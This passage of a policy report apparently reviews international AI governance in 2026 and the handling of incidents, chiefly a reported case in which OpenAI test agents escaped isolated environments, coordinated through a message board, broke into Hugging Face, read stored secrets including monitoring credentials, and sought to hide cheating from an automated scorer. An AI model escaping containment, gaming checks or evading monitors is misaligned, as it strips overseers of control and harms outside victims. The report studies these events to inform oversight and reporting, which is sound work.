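| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organizations at first, including the US, China and Britain | No leading AI power | To cooperate voluntarily on access, skills and trustworthy AI |
| Finnish–Norwegian declaration, September 2026 | 22 countries | President Trump rejected any international scheme a day later | To keep AI under human control |

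### Four summits

At Bletchley, the United States and China acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They promised only to study the risks, develop their own policies and keep talking. A smaller group of governments, without China, also agreed with leading companies that public bodies should help test models before release. The summit's lasting results included British and American institutes to test models and an international report on the evidence, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

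In Seoul the companies made the only promise in the table that involves stopping work. Each would set limits beyond which it considered a risk intolerable and, in the extreme, would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below them. But each company chooses its own limits, judges whether it has reached them and may revise them. The companies had until the Paris summit to publish their policies, and several missed that deadline without penalty. California law has given the promise some force since January 2026 by requiring the largest developers to publish such a policy and follow it, though they still choose its contents.

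The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government said the statement was too vague about global governance and avoided the harder questions of national security. A year later in New Delhi, both countries signed a declaration mostly about access to AI and its economic benefits. At the same summit, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI outright.

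Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, the number of backers roughly tripled, and the danger from frontier models went from a main subject of the text to a minor one. This fits Poirier and Hoffman's suggestion that large groups weaken a text. There may also be a simpler explanation, which is that each host chose the theme and India was more interested in access to AI than in its extreme risks.

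### The UN's resolutions and its scientific panel

The United States sponsored the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI and China sponsored the second, and each supported the other's. Both are recommendations, and neither covers military uses.

Sovereignty became an open dispute in September 2024, when the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as part of a larger agreement on the UN's future. Russia wanted to add a clause barring the UN from intervening in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it. Chatham House notes the criticism that consensus negotiations like these produce only the weakest terms everyone will accept.

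The compact led to two new bodies. In August 2025 the Assembly set up a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue's first meetings were planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel reviews evidence but may not prescribe policy, the dialogue is a forum for discussion, and neither covers military AI. The United States let the resolution creating them pass without a vote. But in February 2026 it voted against appointing the panel's members, and its delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the appointments 117 to 2, with Paraguay casting the other vote against.

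Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute reports that by September 2026 the panel was warning that existing safeguards were "unravelling". Thirteen months is quick for a new UN body, but the panel cannot compel a company to show it anything.

Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI in the General Assembly's annual speeches that month, up from five speakers four years earlier. Mentioning AI commits a speaker to nothing, so the count measures attention rather than willingness to accept limits. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing". The countries that joined the Finnish and Norwegian declaration include Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*.

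### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

The Security Council, unlike the General Assembly, can create obligations for every UN member without a treaty. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. It could in principle do something similar for AI, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution.

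The Security Council's earlier AI meetings had been general. Britain called the first in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). At the first, China said AI must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. South Korea held another meeting in September 2025. There, David Lammy, then Britain's deputy prime minister, said the only way forward was "resilience", according to the United Nations record of the debate. Three months later, four Council members led by Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI's benefits and risks for peace, according to Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

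France called the UN Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026 after a summer in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into outside systems. It was the first Council meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). France argued that AI makes dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for international security. The meeting was a briefing, so the Council did not vote on any limits.

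Four outsiders spoke: Bengio, who is co-chair of the UN panel, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) has the fullest list of their requests. All four wanted better international reporting of AI incidents. Altman also asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, and for secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share warnings. Delangue suggested making companies share complete records of what their agents did.

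Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and ways for states to check what frontier models can do and whether others are keeping their commitments. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop such weapons, so a new ban would mainly add duties for AI developers and a way to check compliance. The ban may have the best chance of his proposals, because Trump told the General Assembly in 2025 that the United States would lead work on an AI system to help verify the convention.

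Bengio asked for much more. The full text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, includes licensing for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance, and a rule that developers must show independent experts that a system is "safe to train and safe to deploy". A regulator enforcing that rule could stop a model before it was trained. Altman came close to this principle when he said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. But Xinhua's account mentions no outside authority that would judge the evidence, and neither chief executive's list includes a pause or a cap on training.

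Bengio also disputed the companies' claim that the race prevents them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he told the Council, but he added that nobody should count on them to do so. Any one company can slow down, but that would not end the race, and in most of the models of racing a company that slows down alone loses ground. A license that every competitor needs would address this problem, at least within one country.

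The governments disagreed about who should make the rules:

- **The United States** accepted dialogue but rejected new institutions. Kratsios said concerns about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", in the words that ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes.
- **China** wanted the UN to be the main channel and called for an early global framework with broad consensus, including emergency response and cooperation across borders. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, also attacked exclusive technology blocs, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026).
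- **Russia** said states should decide on controls at the national level, as Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, report.
- **France** called for common rules under the UN and said AI should advance no faster than people's ability to understand and control it.

China's position would require little of China, although it sounds the most favorable to global governance. The UN has no power to inspect an AI laboratory, and Fu did not propose giving it that power. He also promoted open-source models and the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China initiated. Open models spread the benefits of AI, but nobody can recall them once others have downloaded them, so releasing the strongest models would make a later limit much harder to enforce.

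### Britain's route through the G20

Britain, which will chair the G20 in 2027, proposed to work through that group of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he would seek common global principles and standards for AI to provide transparency and access, strengthen preparedness and make development safe, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). He offered Britain as an "honest broker" with ties to the United States, the EU and China. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband repeated the plan at the Security Council.

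By the end of November the plan had a name but few public details. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes a proposed "Manchester Compact" covering human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. On 27 November a minister said in a written answer that full priorities would follow the G20 summit in Miami in December (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 30 November Burnham asked countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

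The G20 includes the United States and China and is much smaller than the UN, but it works by consensus and issues only political declarations. In 2019 its members endorsed principles calling for AI to be robust, safe and accountable, so another set would add little without reporting duties or tests that have consequences. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead but needs both the United States and China on board. The United States boycotted the 2025 G20 summit in South Africa, so even its attendance is not certain.

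### What the United States and China wrote down

The United States and China have made more progress in direct talks than at the UN. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November.

After the September meeting, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the fact sheet left unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).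 He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and said they should have no illusions about their differences.

After the Shenzhen talks, Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). In September he had been reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve the American lead. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that Bessent said both leaders wanted people always involved in military decisions made with AI.

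| Subject | What officials said | What appeared in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | They should cover the testing of models before release | A dialogue on risks and benefits, in the White House fact sheet |
| Incidents | Each side would alert the other directly | A communication channel, in the same fact sheet, without a definition of an incident |
| Guardrails | Trump called some joint ones necessary | No details |
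| Human control | Both leaders wanted it, according to Bessent | China's account of the Shenzhen talks called for AI "always under human control" |
| Military decisions | People must always be involved | Nothing in the statements released after the talks |

Nothing in the right-hand column is a treaty or limits what either country may train. The fact sheet is one government's account of a meeting. The two sides also use different terms in public. The White House said they had agreed on "super intelligence", but Chinese texts still call the technology AI. That difference is harmless in conversation but could cause a dispute over a treaty's scope.

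The spoken agreement on military decisions is also easy to make. American policy already requires human judgment over the use of force, and no inspector could tell from outside how carefully an officer had considered a machine's recommendation. Exchanging testing methods might do more for safety, because each government would learn which abilities the other considers dangerous without having to reveal a model's weights. Trump and Xi may meet again at the Miami summit in December.

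### Reasons for refusing, and what each government did

American officials most often cite fear of China. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. The government's conduct fits this only in part. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government concerned only with staying ahead would probably have blocked the sales, though supporters argued that they would keep China dependent on American technology.

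Bessent's argument also assumes how the other country would respond to a proposed limit, but neither government has publicly offered to limit training if the other does the same and lets someone check.

Russia's most plainly stated reason is sovereignty, which is probably also behind China's refusal to open its models to outsiders. Yet Russia, China and the United States all belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspections at short notice. So none of them objects to foreign inspectors in principle, which fits Coe and Vaynman's view that what matters is how much an inspection reveals.

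Nearly all governments want economic growth, including those that ask for limits on AI. France wanted AI to advance no faster than people can control it, but in 2023 France and Germany lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act's rules for the most general models, according to Chatham House. Many developing countries care more about getting access to AI than about restricting it. Britain called the Paris statement too weak and wants global safeguards, but it will seek an international agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order makes some sense because domestic rules might drive investment elsewhere, but it means the timing of British law depends partly on the United States and China.

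The American government does restrict its own industry when it sees a threat to national security. In 2026 it used export controls to stop foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, which forced the company to disable both (Miotti 2026, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*). That was much harsher than anything in the Paris statement, and it suggests that the United States objects less to restrictions than to sharing control over them.

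American distrust of UN bodies appears genuine, since the United States voted against the scientific panel and withdrew from the World Health Organization. That distrust explains why the United States prefers to talk to China directly, but not why those talks have also produced no limits.

Unclear definitions are a weaker excuse for having no treaty, because governments have defined frontier AI when they wanted to regulate it. The EU did so in its AI Act, and Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such thresholds go out of date, but a treaty could let a technical body revise them, as the MIRI draft would.

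### The best case for a treaty and the best case against

Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that banning superintelligence is in each country's own interest. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which its owner controls, he says a superintelligence would pursue its own aims, and nobody knows how to prevent that. A country that built one first would therefore lose control along with everyone else. If governments believed this, none would want to build one, and a treaty would mainly have to reassure each of them that the others were not making the mistake of doing so.

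He thinks the ban would be practical for now because so few companies can make advanced chips and the largest data centres are visible from space. Members could answer a breach with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. He concedes that there is "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation" but notes that people once said the same about nuclear non-proliferation. He wants to act soon because he thinks monitoring could become impossible within a few years.

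The monitoring argument is overstated, because satellites are poor at finding the smaller sites that could break a strict limit. Miotti also points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the non-proliferation treaty came into force only in 1970, and fear of retaliation probably explains much of that restraint. The argument from self-interest is stronger because it requires rivals only to share a belief about the technology, not to trust each other's intentions.

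Opponents can accept that superintelligence would be dangerous and still reject a treaty. A ban restrains the countries that obey it, and if one country cheated successfully, a government that had just violated the treaty would control the most dangerous system in the world. A treaty is also slow to change, while a government can adjust its own rules within weeks when a new model turns out to be safer or more dangerous than expected. Limits would delay medical and scientific discoveries, and people would die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. A treaty could also concentrate power, as the MIRI draft would. In a related argument, Delangue told the Security Council that the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI and called for spreading it more widely.

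Much of this disagreement depends on whether the winner of the race could control what it had built. Bessent's fear is reasonable if it could, since coming second might then be disastrous, but without control there would be no advantage in winning. Bengio told the Council that the companies offer "no convincing technical solutions", and Altman and Amodei both said that people could lose control, so the opponents cannot assume that the winner would stay in charge. But a single powerful government that remains confident of control is enough to prevent a ban, and advocates may not be able to persuade every government in time.

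Aguirre suggests that countries could start without a treaty if each one licensed frontier systems, made executives criminally liable for serious harm, banned recursive self-improvement and barred companies that do not comply from its market. A large market such as the EU could put real pressure on companies. Smaller countries would have less leverage, and their own businesses would lose access to the best models.

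### Autonomous weapons as a test of speed

Talks on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without further human action, show how slowly this kind of diplomacy can move. In November 2013, the members of a 1980 convention on conventional weapons agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. A formal group of experts began work in 2017, and governments adopted eleven non-binding principles in 2019. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to start developing international rules.

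The experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). The United States had wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Two months earlier, ministers at a New York forum that Aguirre's institute co-sponsored had called for negotiations on a binding treaty.

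Disagreements over definitions slowed these talks, and states tended to prefer definitions that suited them. In 2018 China proposed a definition covering only weapons that met several conditions, including that no one could switch them off once they were running. Few armies would want such a weapon, so banning it would restrict very little. American policy also changed with the government. In 2023 the United States joined 151 other countries in voting for a UN resolution on the subject, which four countries opposed. In November 2025 it voted against a similar resolution in committee.

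Military development continued during the diplomatic talks. An internal Pentagon memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating, more than a year before the experts' text is due (DefenseScoop, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, December 2026).

If talks on frontier AI moved at the same pace as those on autonomous weapons, counting from the Bletchley summit, governments would agree to start drafting rules in 2036. A single case is a poor basis for a forecast, and the weapons talks are probably slower than average. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and several members have been using increasingly autonomous drones in war. But the diplomats had advantages that AI negotiators lack, including an existing treaty to build on and a long tradition of law about weapons.

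The landmine negotiations show how much of the delay can come from the forum. In 1996 the members of the same convention could agree only on restrictions, so Canada invited countries that wanted a complete ban to negotiate separately. They signed a treaty 14 months later, without the United States, Russia or China. The 22 countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian declaration could try the same approach with frontier AI. They would probably finish sooner than the G20 or the UN, but nearly all the companies they wanted to restrain would be in the United States and China.

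## How the AI incidents of 2026 were handled

Most of the accidents that led France to call the September 2026 Security Council meeting started inside American companies, which handled them largely under their own rules. In the most serious known case, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face caught the intrusion within days but could not tell whose agents were behind it, and OpenAI took nine days to work out that the agents were its own.

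### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, to measure how dangerous its models could be. The agents ran on isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking. Some of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released. Most of the damage came from agents using a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release.

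Agents that were stuck on a problem began leaving one another messages on an internal software service. They then used previously unknown software flaws and exposed login details to reach the internet and enter Hugging Face's systems, where they ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from those 198. Some agents declined to take part.

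The timeline below combines OpenAI's technical report of 26 August with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left one another messages and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team noticed both at around the end of this period |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the internal software service | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
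| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it, told its maker about a flaw and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Got back online and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Continued to work inside OpenAI's network | Hugging Face announced that it had contained an intrusion; OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research cloud | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping the test |
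| 20–21 July | | OpenAI made the connection, told Hugging Face and, a day later, told the public |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the prototype and related models |

OpenAI made the connection about a day after the alert of 19 July, but 23 days after the alert of 27 June and nearly eight weeks after the internal team had seen agents using the message board. The monitoring tool had worked in June, and responders had traced the activity to agents exchanging messages. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or why it mattered. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

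Its response on 19 July was also slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with the help of AI and reported it to law enforcement, which The Decoder identifies as the FBI. The company first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers instead.

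OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. OpenAI was still notifying the owners of other affected services on 28 July. The technical report's chapter on the initial response lists no government agency among those OpenAI told.

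OpenAI also struggled to find everything it needed to turn off, even though all the models were on systems it controlled. By 23 July its staff had reported that all work with the prototype's model family had stopped. On 25 July OpenAI halted training and use of the prototype and models derived from it. On 29 July, nine days after identifying the source of the attack, it shut down one more version that it had since found.

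The first public explanation also needed correcting. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the models were trying to get the test's answers. At OpenAI's request, the research groups METR and Redwood Research then examined the agents' behavior. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, they found that the agents already had a way to produce answers. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could hide their cheating from it. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

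### Two partial pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial and error, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI did not give the start and end dates. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after the two weeks, while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead. Other research and product work also continued.

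OpenAI said it slowed down because of the breach and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be exceptionally good at hacking. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier said that the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. But when OpenAI announced its new safeguards, it told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The breach probably influenced the timing, but it is unclear how much of the pause would have happened without it.

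Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic disclosed the pause only around the start of September. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm's restraint encourages its rival to hold back only if the rival can see it in time, so announcing a pause weeks later does little to encourage restraint.

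### Whether OpenAI crossed its own line

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI has promised that if a model under development reaches this level, it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

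Several outside experts thought the models in the breach had met this standard. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, who said that "a plain reading" of the policy supported this view. Johnston also saw room for dispute, because the flaws the agents used might not cover "all severity levels". In July, OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold.

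Johnston's doubt concerns only the first way of reaching the threshold. On the second way, OpenAI's own technical report concludes that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the policy's wording. OpenAI could reply that no single model had shown the full ability, because hundreds of agents had pooled their work and used login details that people had left exposed. The policy does not specify whether a group of agents counts.

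OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level below Critical. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the company's first model to reach Critical, which implies that the prototype had not. Being a research model would not have exempted the prototype from safeguards, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires for Critical models during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

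The rating made little difference to the prototype, which OpenAI had already stopped using, but it mattered for Astra. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, continued some of its training under stricter security, and released it on 3 September. Whether this kept the promise to halt depends on when OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, which OpenAI itself judged. OpenAI was also rewriting the policy at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

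### Models that the US government stopped

American officials put two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls that summer. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended both models entirely for several weeks before restoring access. Anthropic presumably could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones.

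Officials then decided that GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities. OpenAI had to delay the full release and split the model into restricted tiers, though it is less clear whether officials used a formal export order or informal pressure. Nolan describes the administration as acting "with few rules or transparency". Developers had little published guidance on which abilities would trigger a restriction or how to get one lifted.

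The government could therefore act against a frontier model without a new law. But it controlled who could use the models, and the July breach came from OpenAI's internal tests. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the breach even though officials had restricted its release.

### What the reporting laws would have required

California and New York have laws that set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents, though New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) summarizes the deadlines and fines in California's law, SB 53.

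| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline and recipient | Largest fine | Report on the July breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Five days for a cybersecurity breach; the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Probably due by 25 July for GPT-5.6 Sol; unclear for the unreleased prototype |
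| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life; the state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases | $1 million per violation | Due by 4 August if the breach qualified |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None, because the law was not in force; otherwise due by 23 July |

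The dates are based on the assumption that OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on 20 July. The European Commission could not impose fines for violating these duties until 2 August. The AI Kill Switch Act is still a proposal, so it did not require anyone to report the breach or shut anything down.

It is unclear whether California's SB 53 covered the July breach. The law counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the breach hurt nobody. The law also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke such deception. The breach may qualify because the agents tampered with records of their actions, and ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception. But OpenAI could argue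 that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than the company, and that the risk of catastrophe had not materially increased.

SB 53 may matter more to the dispute over the Critical threshold, because it holds OpenAI to its published safety policy. If the prototype or Astra had reached Critical and OpenAI had failed to halt development as promised, California could seek a fine. The maximum fine for one violation is probably less than OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the breach. Experts told Forlini that this computing cost between $4 million and $15 million.

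None of these duties would have produced a warning before the intrusion, because the deadlines start only when a company discovers an incident or determines that one has occurred. A company that monitors its models poorly therefore has longer to report. A 72-hour duty to report any serious escape from a test environment could have worked better. On 5 July OpenAI's responders found that someone or something had taken control of the internal software service, so a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. But a rule that broad would also produce many reports of harmless faults, which officials would need enough staff to sort through.

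About five weeks after the disclosure, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Missing functions

Nobody at OpenAI was responsible for connecting the warnings from May, June and early July, and the company had no clear rule for when staff had to stop a test. OpenAI has since begun to fill these gaps. Its new monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a serious problem. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also deciding who may approve a restart, which matters because it had restarted the tests on 7 July without understanding what had gone wrong.

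OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI tested the monitoring on a case it had already studied closely. Its researchers had also used what they learned from the investigation to make a monitor better at spotting this kind of behavior.

There were also gaps outside the company. Hugging Face had no single place to ask all the AI developers whether the agents were theirs. Having one might have saved several days. No outside body could rule on the Critical threshold or decide when training was safe to resume, and there was no agreed procedure for warning other governments. In their open letter, published a week after the disclosure, AI company employees asked the US government to help build tools for pacing development.

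No independent investigator had access to the whole record either. METR and Redwood had unusually good access, with about 1,300 transcripts and conversations with OpenAI staff. But OpenAI limited their review to events between 7 and 13 July, so they could not assess the missed warnings in May and June or the response after 19 July. In September OpenAI was still working on a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. "Right now we don't have one," Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios.

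### Larger and hidden events

The public knows about the breach partly because the victim had good monitoring and chose to publish what it found. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models in the following weeks. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its tests, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). These reports may reflect a real increase in such behavior, or companies and testers may have started looking harder for it.

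The number of disclosed cases is a poor guide to the total. If companies noticed 90% of serious incidents and disclosed 90% of those, five public cases would mean about six in all. If they noticed only 10% and disclosed half of those, the total would be 100. Nobody knows the real percentages, and they are probably lower for military projects and for incidents with no outside victim to complain.

The July breach was also easier to stop than some others might be. The agents left written reasoning that investigators could read, pursued a narrow goal, and depended on OpenAI's computers. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could cut off their access and shut the models down, which it could not have done to a copy running on somebody else's chips.

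## What an international response protocol would need

*Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a 2014 newspaper article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, compares the prospect of AI to a message from a superior alien civilization saying it will arrive in a few decades. People would probably not reply, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on," but the four scientists thought this was more or less how people were treating AI.

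Astronomers had by then prepared for a message from aliens, though less thoroughly than the comparison implies. Under the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989), anyone who detects a possible signal should rule out natural and human causes and tell other observatories and national authorities. Once the evidence looks credible, the discoverer should inform astronomers everywhere and the UN secretary-general, and nobody should reply until international consultations have taken place.

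The current version of the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* dates from 1 June 2026. Under it, discoverers should have more than one organization check the evidence, ideally with different instruments. They need not disclose their checks until they have confirmed the discovery, but must then promptly report it to the public, other scientists and the UN. They should also store the data in at least two places.

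These principles for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) bind nobody. A committee of the academy adopted them by vote, and Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) explain in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that the group revising them decided against having institutions or individuals sign. According to the academy's press release (International Academy of Astronautics, 2026), the update involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners. The group invited roughly that many people to comment on a late draft, and 30 of them filled in the main form. Kovdria (2026) notes in *The 2026 Update of the SETI Declaration from a Legal Standpoint* that no universally binding law covers the field either. An observatory that ignored the principles would therefore risk little beyond its colleagues' disapproval.

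The hardest question, how to decide on a reply, also remains open. The academy left that procedure to a separate agreement in 1989, and the new text does the same 37 years later. Neither version covers an extraterrestrial arrival. The principles suit a faint signal from a distant star, which won't become more dangerous within a week, so astronomers have time to confirm it before warning others. People responding to an AI system that was copying itself could not safely wait for confirmation before giving a warning.

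### Existing systems for warning other countries

Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed on a duty to warn one another of nuclear accidents. When the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement for two days, until after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* was adopted on 26 September and took effect on 27 October. It needed the consent of only three states, and the United Nations Treaty Series (1986) records that Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway gave theirs on the day it was adopted.

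| System | When to warn | Deadline | Who can order others to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| SETI principles | After confirming a discovery | "Promptly" | Nobody |
| Nuclear accident convention | When a radioactive release could matter to another country | "Forthwith" | Nobody |
| International Health Regulations | When an event may become an international emergency | 24 hours after assessing it | Nobody; the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) can make recommendations |
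| US–Soviet hotline | When a leader chooses | None | Nobody |

The last column is the main reason these systems exist. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to report the time, place and likely cause of an accident and how it expects the radioactive material to spread, and to keep a contact point available around the clock. But the state need not shut down a reactor or admit an inspector, and the treaty sets no penalty for a late warning. Nuclear weapons are not on its list of covered facilities, so reporting an accident with one is voluntary. States could probably agree on a similar AI treaty quickly after a disaster, but it would contain only the notification part of a protocol.

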